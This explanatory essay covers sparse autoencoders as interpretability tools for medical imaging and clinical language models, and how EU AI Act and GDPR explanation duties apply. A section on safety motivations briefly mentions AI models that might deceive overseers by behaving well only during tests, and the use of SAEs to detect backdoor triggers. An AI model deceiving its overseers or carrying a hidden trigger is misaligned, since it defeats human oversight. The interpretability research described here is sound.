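# Sparse autoencoders as explanation tools in clinical and regulated AI

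## What a sparse autoencoder does, and two things an explanation can be for

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a larger network's internal numbers as a short list of active items from a long dictionary. Each item, or feature, ideally stands for one thing a person can recognise. AI safety researchers took up the method in 2023 to find out what language models compute. Since 2024, other groups have trained SAEs on models that analyse X-rays, CT and MRI scans, tissue slides and mammograms, and presented the features as a way for clinicians to see why a model produced its output. Regulators are asking for explanations too. Whether SAEs can serve safety researchers, clinicians and regulators depends on how the method works and what each group needs an explanation for.

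### Images, activations and crowded neurons

The larger network in the medical studies is usually a foundation model, which its makers pretrain on a very large set of images (sometimes with text) and others reuse for several clinical tasks. As an image passes through the network, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for the whole image or for each patch of it. The embedding is the final activation, which the model outputs as its summary of the image. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) uses two such models. BiomedParse, a biomedical model, turns an image into 1,536 numbers, and DINOv3, a general-purpose model, turns it into 1,024. A developer can fit a small classifier on these numbers to detect, say, a tumour without changing the foundation model, but a radiologist can't interpret the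 numbers themselves.

Interpreting these numbers one at a time mostly fails, because each is the output of one neuron, and a neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and reports one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and call a unit monosemantic if it responds to only one recognisable concept.

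The usual explanation is superposition. A layer with *d* neurons has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but the training data may contain far more than *d* useful concepts. The network can still give each concept its own direction if the directions overlap a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, studied this in very small networks, including one that had to store five concepts in two dimensions. Five directions spread evenly around a plane lie 72 degrees apart, so a concept of strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. A threshold can remove these false readings if concepts rarely occur together, but if they often do, the overlaps add up and make the readings wrong. Superposition therefore works well only when concepts are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs. As a side effect,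 each neuron responds partly to many concepts, because it is only one axis of the space.

Superposition is probably not the only reason that single neurons respond to more than one thing. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron in a model that has to predict which of four equally common, mutually exclusive outcomes will occur. If the neuron fires for the first outcome only, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for the first two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The mixed neuron gives the lower loss, even though nothing is in superposition. This is one reason they stopped trying to build networks in which each neuron represents one thing and began decomposing trained networks instead.

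### The autoencoder and its penalty

An SAE has two layers. The encoder multiplies the activation *x* by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero. This gives one strength per feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results up to rebuild the activation:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

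Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature *i* and $d_i$ its direction, a vector of length 1. There are usually more features than dimensions. Training lowers the loss

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

over a large collection of activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second charges a price λ for each unit of feature strength, and this is what drives most strengths to zero. (The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise halve every strength, double every direction, and pay half the penalty for the same reconstruction.) No term in the loss rewards a feature for meaning something to a person. The hope is that sparse features will turn out to be meaningful ones.

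For example, suppose the dictionary has three unit directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). One exact reconstruction uses the first direction at strength 1.2 and the second at strength 1.6, for a sparsity penalty of 2.8. Another uses only the third direction, at strength 2, for a penalty of 2. Both reconstructions have zero error, so the second has the lower loss.

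That is the right answer if the network uses (0.6, 0.8) as one concept. But suppose the first direction means "mass", the second means "calcification", and later layers use the two separately. The penalty is still lower for the single merged feature, and the mistake can't be detected from the reconstruction, which is perfect. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes this failure with the example of "red" and "triangle", which an SAE may merge into "red triangle" so that one fewer feature is active.

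The penalty also distorts strengths. With λ = 0.4 and only the third direction in use, the loss at strength *c* is (2 − *c*)² + 0.4*c*, which is smallest at *c* = 1.8. Reducing *c* from 2 to 1.8 lowers the penalty by more than it raises the error, so the trained SAE understates the feature by a tenth, an effect called shrinkage.

Several variants address one or other of these problems. A TopK SAE, described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keeps the K largest encoder outputs for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the limit across a whole batch of inputs, so that a complicated image can use more features than a plain one. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the gated SAE to correct shrinkage. One part of its encoder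 chooses the active features and another estimates their strengths, with the penalty on the first part only. A Matryoshka SAE trains several nested dictionaries at once, and each has to reconstruct the activation using only its own features.

The two-dimensional case also shows why selection matters. If the encoder measures (1.2, 1.6) along each of the three directions, it gets 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Keeping all three gives a reconstruction of (2.4, 3.2), which is twice as long as the original. TopK with K = 1 keeps only the 2 and reconstructs the original exactly.

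The nesting in a Matryoshka SAE addresses a different problem. As a dictionary grows, a general feature can stop firing on cases that a narrower feature covers. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a feature that fired on female words in a dictionary of 300. In a dictionary of 1,000, the matching feature no longer fired on the name "Lily" because a narrower feature did. The same effect in a mammography model could leave a "mass" feature inactive on the spiky masses that worry radiologists most. Bussmann and colleagues report that nested dictionaries reduce this effect but make reconstruction slightly less accurate. In medical work, Wesp and colleagues combine Matryoshka with BatchTopK, and Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) adapt the gated design for chest X-rays in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*. None of these designs makes the dictionary unique,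 since more than one set of features can give a low error and training with another random seed can produce a different set.

### Why safety researchers wanted it

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have worked on sparse coding since the 1990s (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to the activations of two small language models. To test whether the features were meaningful, they had a language model describe each one from text that activated it, then predict from the description alone where else it would activate. The features scored higher than neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, though the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer. Some features still scored poorly. The scores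 are correlations, and those for the first five features in one dictionary ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

Weeks later, Bricken and colleagues published a more detailed study. They trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. It was still unclear whether the method would work on a model that people used. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that it could, using Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token (a word or word fragment). One feature fired on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

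Cunningham and colleagues undertook their work because nobody understands why AI systems make the decisions they do, and future systems might deceive people. Barez and colleagues argue for examining a model's internals because a deceptive model could behave well for as long as behavioural tests last. Templeton and colleagues searched Claude for features connected with deception, security holes in code, flattery and biological weapons, and found some. They warn against reading much into this, because a model can represent lying without lying itself, and any model trained on novels must represent it.

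Bricken and colleagues write that a good dictionary would let a developer, among other things, measure how much a feature contributes to a layer's output, watch for a particular feature while the model runs, change the model's behaviour by changing a feature's strength, and show that the network uses a given property of the data on a given example. Some of this has reached practice. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 safety audit of Claude in which Anthropic analysed the model's internal activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes researchers who compare SAE features before and after an update to diagnose what changed, and others who use them to look for backdoors, hidden triggers that switch a model to bad behaviour. Orgad and colleagues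 say that published cases with a demonstrated practical result are still a small fraction of the literature, and that most such methods need direct access to the model's weights. Hospitals that buy a finished product often lack the access that its developer has.

### A reason for the reader, or a check on the model

Everything on Bricken's list is work for someone who, unlike a clinician, can inspect the model's internals. Orgad and colleagues say that clinicians need rationales, stated in terms of features, to justify a diagnosis, while developers need insight into mechanisms and policymakers need summaries of a whole system. These needs come down to two purposes for an explanation, providing a rationale and verifying internals. A rationale is a reason for one output, written for the person reading it. Verifying internals means testing a claim about what a model computes, including whether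 it relies on something it should not. Verification requires an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it reports what the model used to reach its output. A rationale can work in conversation without being faithful, as long as the reader understands it and finds it sensible.

In an invented example, a model gives a mammogram a 91% probability of cancer. The software runs an SAE on the embedding and lists the most active feature, "spiculated mass" (a mass with spiky edges). The radiologist sees such a mass and agrees. But in the hospital that supplied the training data, women with suspicious findings had their second scan on a different machine, and the embedding also contains a feature for that machine's image texture. The machine is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the data but is not medical evidence.

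The software's list can mislead because it ranks features by strength, while a feature's effect on the output also depends on the weight the classifier gives its direction. If the classifier on top of the embedding is linear with weights *w*, feature *i* adds $f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$ to the score before the score becomes a probability. Say the mass feature has strength 5 but its direction has a weight of only 0.02, so it adds 0.1. The texture feature has strength 1 and weight 3, so it adds 3. A probability of 91% corresponds to a total score of about 2.3. Ablation means setting a chosen feature to zero and measuring how the output changes. Ablating the mass feature lowers the probability to 90%, and ablating the texture feature instead lowers it to 33%.

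The rationale in this case describes the breast correctly but misstates how the model reached its score. This patient was not harmed, because she has a real mass. The next patient is harmed, because her early cancer appears on a scan from the ordinary machine and gets a low score, so no alert appears and nobody asks for a reason. Radiologists who read only the rationales for flagged cases could go on agreeing with them for years. A developer who ran the ablation over a few thousand scans would find the problem in an afternoon, but the resulting table would not help a radiologist reading a single scan.

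Abdulaal and colleagues recognize part of this danger. They object that a report from an ordinary vision-language model may not be faithful to the image encoder's computations, and they use an SAE to base the report on the encoder's own activations. This helps because the text then starts from something the encoder represents. In the invented case, however, the embedding also contained the mass feature. A feature can be in the embedding without the output depending on it, and an SAE alone does not show whether the output does. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same distinction for language models. A feature may predict sentiment, be useful for steering it, or carry the model's own judgement of it, and each claim needs its own test.

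The same division applies to older explanation methods. A saliency map highlights the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. It does not show which feature there mattered, so a map that highlights a mass cannot distinguish the effect of its spiky edge from that of the scanner's texture over it. A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts that people have named in advance, such as "mass" or "calcification", and computes the output from those predictions. The named concepts are then part of the computation, but someone has to label them and train the model to predict them, and a concept score can itself depend on a shortcut. A concept activation vector leaves the model unchanged. The developer collects images with and without a concept, finds the direction in activation space that separates them, and measures how much the output changes as the activations move in that direction.

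Concept bottlenecks and concept activation vectors require someone to think of the concept first. An SAE learns features without a list of concepts, and people name them after training. This is its main attraction for finding a shortcut nobody suspected. When someone already suspects a particular shortcut, a more direct method may well work better. Lamsiyah and colleagues report one comparison in which the task was to make a language model answer in a chosen language. A direction computed straight from the activations scored 84.5, while an SAE-based one scored 42.3. The two used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. Still, a hospital that already suspects its second scanner would do better to start by testing for the scanner directly.

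## What medical papers say the method is for

Researchers who train SAEs on medical models give four main reasons: clinicians will trust a model more if they can see what it represents, they need grounds to justify and document their decisions, someone has to catch the model's failures, and regulators want transparency. These reasons call for different evidence. An engineer can show that a model depends on the make of the scanner by testing the model alone, but showing that radiologists will trust the model requires studying radiologists.

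Seven studies from 2024 to 2026, on chest X-rays, mammograms, CT and MRI scans and prostate tissue, give an idea of how often each reason comes up. They are only a sample of the literature, and sorting the stated reasons takes some judgement.

### Trust and adoption

Six of the seven papers cite trust or clinical adoption as a reason for using the method. Abdulaal and colleagues first cite workload. They want to automate part of radiology reporting, since Britain's National Health Service performs more than 43 million radiological procedures a year. They argue that reports faithful to the image model could "engender more trust". They also want to reduce costs by avoiding fine-tuning a language model with billions of parameters.

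In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts chest X-ray reports. They open by claiming that interpretability can improve safety, transparency and trust. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) studied MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and reports. They hope for more "trustworthy medical AI systems". In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) writes that understanding a model's decisions is essential to its adoption in clinics.

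Statements like these can confuse trust with trustworthiness. A system is trustworthy if it works reliably and for the right reasons, and technical tests can provide evidence that it does. Trust is an attitude that users may have toward a system with or without good reason. In the invented mammography case, for example, the radiologist trusted a model that relied on the scanner.

### Justifying and documenting a decision

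Wesp and colleagues give the fullest list of reasons for using sparse autoencoders. They write that physicians must justify decisions, detect failure modes and document their reasoning, but cannot inspect a model's internals.

That is a sensible argument for wanting named features, but the paper's experiment does not involve clinical decisions. According to the paper, the scans exclude pathological cases, and the features describe the type of scan, the imaging plane, the anatomy in view and the patient's demographics. A feature for abdominal CT would not help a physician who has to record why she suspected a tumour.

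Justification is an easier purpose to defend in prostate pathology. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the arrangement of its glands, sorted into Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, tied 69 features to structures in those patterns, such as cribriform glands, which have sieve-like holes. They argue that the structures matter as much as the grade. Cribriform glands, for instance, tend to go with worse outcomes, which the overall grade may not fully capture. Pathologists also often disagree near the boundaries between patterns, so a grade alone is hard to check.

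Gleason grading suits this kind of explanation unusually well because glandular structures define the grade, so a pathologist would justify a grade by pointing to them. In mammography, a spiky edge is evidence of cancer but doesn't define it, and a biopsy can prove the radiologist wrong even if her reasons were good. Success in Gleason grading would therefore not show that named features can justify diagnoses in general.

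### Failures and the law

Four of the studies are also about failures, and their results are usually meant for a developer to act on. Nakka looked for confounders in a mammography model and found a feature that responds to a background region whether or not the image contains a suspicious calcification. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) looked for features that distinguish two ways of preparing and scanning prostate tissue, then switched them off before predicting whether the cancer would return. Their aim is a model that keeps working when the laboratory changes its equipment, and they make no appeal to clinicians' trust. On conditions absent from training, the average gain over the original model was 0.75 percentage points.

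Bouzid and colleagues wanted to understand the model and control its failures. Strengthening or weakening features might let a developer stop MAIRA-2 from reporting findings on which it is unreliable, or from inventing sentences about a phone call to a physician. They write that interpretable features may help "model builders" design safer models. Wesp and colleagues, by contrast, list detecting failures among physicians' duties, but they did not test whether a physician could detect one with the paper's features.

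A larger sample might contain more work of this kind. Renzulli and colleagues cite a study that used SAEs to debug melanoma detectors, and Witte and colleagues describe another in which experts identify features for ink and staining artefacts and mask them.

Only Zafeiriou and colleagues name a law in their main text. They write that European guidance and the EU's AI Act emphasize transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems. In response, they offer the pathologist two checks, maps showing where the named structures are and the change in the grade when the software removes the features behind those maps. They do not connect either check to a particular article of the Act, and they leave a study with pathologists to future work.

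The second check is still unusual because it would give the pathologist some verification of the model's internals along with a rationale. It is unclear whether she could make sense of it during routine work.

The other six studies present the method as a way to give clinicians explanations or help developers find failures, and none mentions a legal duty. So if researchers are moving from checking models toward giving users explanations, regulation is unlikely to be the only cause. Many researchers seem to have assumed from the start that clinicians want explanations.

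### The argument for medical language models

The most developed argument for using SAEs in clinics concerns language models that read patient records and suggest diagnoses or treatments. It comes from *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026), a viewpoint article that reports no experiments. The article starts from medical education, where teachers assess a student's reasoning as well as the answer. Language models do well on licensing-exam-style questions, but when researchers gave advanced models real cases from an intensive care unit, the models missed diagnoses and failed to follow guidelines. Metzger and colleagues conclude that medicine needs tests of a model's intermediate steps, and that SAEs might provide them.

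The best example in the medical papers is a model that recommends an unsafe drug. It may have failed to account for an allergy stated in the prompt, or it may have learned a false association in training. The recommendation looks the same either way, but a developer would fix the two faults differently. If no allergy feature became active, that would suggest the model had not detected the allergy. If one did, the developer would still have to find out why it didn't change the recommendation.

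Metzger and colleagues call SAEs "post hoc auditing tools rather than clinical validation tools". Features can suggest how a model might be failing, but they cannot establish that a recommendation is correct or safe. Each SAE also describes only one layer, and following features through several layers does not faithfully reconstruct the model's reasoning.

A second example is less convincing. A model concludes that a patient has acute heart failure, and the physician sees a list of active features: fluid in the lung tissue, an enlarged heart on the X-ray, congestive heart failure, and Xarelto. Metzger and colleagues say that these features raise suspicion without confirming the diagnosis, and that the output would be more meaningful if features for a raised blood marker and a weakly pumping heart were also active. But any of these features could be active just because the words are in the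 chart. "Congestive heart failure" nearly repeats the conclusion, and Xarelto is an anticoagulant, not a treatment for heart failure. The physician could find all of this in the record herself, but she would learn something new if the list showed which items the model's conclusion depended on.

Metzger and colleagues nonetheless suggest adding such explanations to the electronic health record, as a flowchart or a short text with an indication of uncertainty, partly to foster trust. This fits poorly with their description of SAEs as auditing tools, since a physician on a ward cannot audit a model.

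Metzger and colleagues estimate that the computing for one SAE costs $1,000 to $4,000, and easily more than $10,000 once developers try several sizes and sparsity levels. Physicians would also have to name the features, and they would not always agree. For a feature that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin", one might write "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". Metzger and colleagues want hospitals to share the work and record such disagreements. In four of the seven studies, the researchers avoided the expense of having physicians name the features by using language models, so no clinician had to look at them.

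### What the studies measured

For each of the seven studies, the table lists the stated reasons for using sparse autoencoders and the outcomes the researchers measured. "None reported" means that none appeared in the paper's main text.

| Study | Model and images | Reasons given | Outcomes measured | Clinicians' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulaal and colleagues | Rad-DINO, chest X-rays | Trust; lower cost | Quality of generated reports | One radiologist reviewed 165 sentences |
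| Bouzid and colleagues | MAIRA-2, chest X-rays and reports | Trust; safety; control of errors | Accuracy of feature names and effects of steering, both scored by language models | None reported |
| Nakka | Mammo-CLIP, mammograms | Adoption; finding confounders | Classification with features kept or removed; overlap with marked regions | None reported |
| Renzulli and colleagues | MedCLIP, chest X-rays | Transparency; trust | Correlation of features with findings; names checked by a model | None reported |
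| Wesp and colleagues | BiomedParse and DINOv3, CT and MRI | Justification; documentation; detecting failures; trust | Reconstruction; anatomical classification; image retrieval; names checked by a model | None reported |
| Witte and colleagues | H0-mini, prostate tissue | Robustness to changes in scanning and preparation | Relapse prediction under several conditions; a robustness index | Two authors from a pathology institute; no evaluation of features by pathologists |
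| Zafeiriou and colleagues | UNI2-h, prostate tissue | Trust; justification; EU law | Agreement with pathologists; change in grading after feature removal | Existing grades and annotations only |

One of the seven studies names a law. Of the four reasons, Abdulaal and colleagues and Renzulli and colleagues give only trust. Bouzid and colleagues would be a third such case if steering were counted as control rather than as detecting failures. None of the seven studies reports measuring clinicians' trust.

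The study by Abdulaal and colleagues comes closest to testing trust. A specialist radiologist reviewed sentences from 30 reports written by their system, a competing model and a simple baseline. Their system's reports needed 7% fewer edits and had almost half the rate of significant errors. This is useful evidence about the quality of the reports, though it comes from a single reader. It can't show that the features affected trust, because the radiologist could have given the same marks to equally good reports from an opaque system. In their introduction, Abdulaal and colleagues write that faithful reports "could" lead to more trust. In the discussion, they describe a system that enhances transparency and trustworthiness, though they never tested trust.

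Most of these papers are early technical work, and there is little point in asking radiologists whether they trust a feature before anyone knows that it means something. Wesp, Renzulli, Witte and Zafeiriou, each writing with colleagues, all list expert evaluation as future work. Some of the technical results also bear on trustworthiness. Zafeiriou and colleagues found that removing the features named after Gleason pattern 3 or 5 eliminated most of the model's calls of that pattern, so the names have something to do with how the model grades.

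But these results do not show how clinicians will use an explanation, and more trust is not always an improvement. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 scans, and radiologists accept 70 of its right answers and 4 of its 10 wrong ones. Adding explanations raises those numbers to 85 and 9. A questionnaire would probably record more trust, since the radiologists now accept 94 outputs instead of 74, but they also accept more than twice as many errors. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers would have to show clinicians right and wrong outputs, with and without the features, and count how many of each they accept.

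## What regulators ask for, and who is meant to receive it

The study on Gleason grading cites the EU's AI Act without specifying an article. The article matters because lawmakers have created several duties called explainability, and different people owe them to different recipients. In the invented mammography case, an inspector could demand a description of the model, the hospital could expect instructions for interpreting its scores, and the patient might want a reason for her own result. An ablation table showing that the model relied on the scanner would go in the inspector's file, and the patient would probably never see it.

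### How a medical model becomes high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 reserves its heavier duties for high-risk systems, and a system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex I, which lists product laws, including the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The second is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control.

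Models that analyse medical images normally become high-risk through Annex I of the AI Act. Under the MDR, software that informs diagnosis or treatment belongs in class IIa or higher. Its manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Manufacturers certify most class I devices themselves, so class I software is not high-risk by this route. The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which places the system on the market (here the manufacturer), and the deployer, which uses it (here the hospital).

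Under the MDR, a manufacturer must validate its software, manage its risks, give the notified body a technical file, and give users instructions that cover performance, limitations and remaining risks. None of these duties requires the manufacturer to explain how the software reached a particular output. In June 2025 the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and its AI Board issued joint guidance on how the MDR and the AI Act fit together. Under the guidance, a high-risk device must meet both laws, but the manufacturer can keep a single technical file.

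### The manufacturer's file and the hospital's instructions

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market. The readers are national authorities and notified bodies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It lets small and mid-sized companies present the documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

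Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain, including the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the system optimises, the relevance of its parameters, and the testing procedures and results. Of the duties in the Act, this one comes closest to requiring verification of a model's internals. A developer who had trained an SAE and ablated its features over a few thousand scans could include the results here. But Annex IV does not prescribe any technique, and a manufacturer could probably complete the file without examining the model's activations.

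Many manufacturers build on a foundation model from another company or a university, and may not be able to inspect it. Article 25 requires the model's supplier and the provider of the high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The amending Regulation made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. Suppliers that publish their components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Manufacturers can usually read an open model's activations without such an agreement.

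Article 13 requires the provider to inform the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions covering the intended purpose, the level of accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. In the mammography case, the manufacturer would have to tell the hospital if it knew that scores dropped on the ordinary scanner. If it had never checked, it might have nothing to report, although a regulator could argue that trouble with a new scanner was foreseeable.

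Two further items in Article 13 concern explanations more directly, and both begin with "where applicable". One covers the system's technical capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining its output, and the other covers information that helps deployers interpret the output. On a narrow reading, a provider whose system can't explain itself has nothing to declare under the first. The provider still has a general duty to make the output interpretable, but the text doesn't clearly require a reason for each mammogram's result. For a cancer probability, a calibrated score, a threshold and error rates for different groups of patients might be enough.

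Article 14, on human oversight, is more relevant to the radiologist. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. When interpreting the output, they should take account of "the interpretation tools and methods available". A list of named features would count as one such tool, but the article does not require the provider to build it. An unfaithful list could even undermine the article's purpose, since the radiologist in the mammography case became less likely to override the model after reading one.

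For its part, the hospital must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. A separate duty, already in force, requires providers and deployers to support their staff's AI literacy, but since the 2026 amendment they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. A radiologist may therefore receive an explanation without anyone having checked that she can interpret it.

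### The patient's right to a reason

Article 86 is the only provision of the Act that gives a person a right to have an individual decision explained. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then require the deployer, which in a medical case would be the hospital, to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

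However, the right covers only systems listed in Annex III, which does not include software for reading mammograms or tissue slides. A woman whose cancer such software missed has no claim under Article 86, even though the software is high-risk. Annex III does list a few health-related uses: systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare services, systems that assess risk and set prices for health insurance, and systems that prioritise emergency calls or triage emergency patients.

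A patient whom a hospital sent to the back of the emergency queue because of a triage score could ask for an explanation. Some triage tools are also medical devices. For these, the amending Regulation directs the provider to the assessment procedure in device law but doesn't remove the tool from Annex III, so the patient should keep this right. The hospital might only have to tell her that the software ranked her by pulse, temperature and reported symptoms, and that a nurse confirmed the ranking, which describes the main elements of the decision without examining the model's internals.

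Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, assumes that the legislators had the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in mind. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Article 15(1)(h) gives people subject to such decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

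The EU Court of Justice defined that right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as inadequate. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it, but it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to the relevant authority or court, which would weigh her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

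Because of the word "actually", the explanation must be faithful as well as clear, so a plausible account that did not match the processing would fail. But few patients could use the ruling against an imaging model, because Article 22 normally does not cover cases where a radiologist reads the scan and makes her own decision. The ruling could apply if she merely approved the model's score. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated the score itself as an automated decision because the lender drew strongly on it.

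The Court's suggestion about changing the data describes what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation, which is easy to misread. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical case in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. A bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. If she saves $5,000 a year as planned, she will be 34 when she reapplies, and the model may treat a 34-year-old with $14,000 differently. It may even reject a balance above $14,000. The explanation was true of the one data point the bank tested, but the applicant could not tell how far beyond that point it held.

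Günther and colleagues propose that providers attach a card stating those limits. In one of their examples, an applicant reads on the card that saving 100 Deutschmarks or more will bring approval as long as she does not open a checking account, and that a change of job may alter the result. The cards are for tabular data about people. What a patient could sensibly vary in a mammogram is less clear, since she can't change the texture of a mass and would not think to ask about texture that comes from the scanner.

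### A scorecard for explanation methods

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, April 2026) is an attempt to work out which explanation methods suit which of these duties. It covered ten methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs. It did not cover SAEs, which need the model's activations. The study rated each method from 1 to 5 on properties in three groups: faithfulness, robustness (whether the explanation stays the same when the input barely changes, and resists manipulation) and complexity. A legal expert among the three authors then judged which properties each article requires.

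The final score averages the groups:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\frac{\sum_s \lambda_s\, q_s}{\sum_s \lambda_s}$$

Here *n* is the number of groups the article requires, $q_s$ is the method's rating on property *s* divided by 5, and $\lambda_s$ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial one. The study gives a method zero if the method works at the wrong level, for example if it describes only the whole model but is proposed as a way to explain a single decision.

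SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input variables according to how much each contributed, ranked first for every duty. It scored 0.80 for Article 86, 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14, and 0.76 for Article 11 with Annex IV. For Article 86, its group scores were 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, which average 0.8. Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the rankings.

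Anchors, the runner-up for Article 86, shows a weakness in the averaging. The method finds a short if-then rule for a prediction, but it got the lowest possible rating for stability because it searches at random and can return a different rule on each run. Sovrano and colleagues treat stability as mandatory under Article 86, yet Anchors still scored 0.68 because a perfect rating for brevity offset the low one. A person who asked twice about the same decision could get two different reasons from the second-best method on the list. If stability is mandatory, the formula should include a minimum stability rating that high ratings on other criteria cannot offset.

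SHAP's first place is also open to doubt. Sovrano and colleagues rate it 5 out of 5 on two measures of faithfulness, but they note that this rating holds for exact values and that the usual approximations can be worse. Günther and colleagues cite mathematical results showing that SHAP values can be uninformative about complex models, and studies in which an adversary manipulated the values. Medical image models are complex, so this disagreement would have to be settled before anyone relied on the ranking for them.

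Sovrano and colleagues had ChatGPT draft the ratings, then revised every one after reviewing the literature. They call the results meaningful only for comparing these ten methods and do not present the scores as proof of compliance. The legal half of the exercise also relies heavily on interpretation. Article 86 requires explanations to be clear and meaningful. It is reasonable to read this as also requiring them to be faithful, stable and brief, but no court has yet confirmed that reading.

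### Dates, fines and an unfinished reform

As of December 2026, Articles 11, 13 and 14 do not apply to any medical device. The European Union postponed them, along with the other main duties for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems, which include medical devices. The postponement does not cover Article 86, which is in another chapter and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk only start to apply in December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can use the Article 86 right before then.

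Many existing products may be exempt for longer. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and this deadline may cover systems intended for public hospitals if those hospitals count as public authorities.

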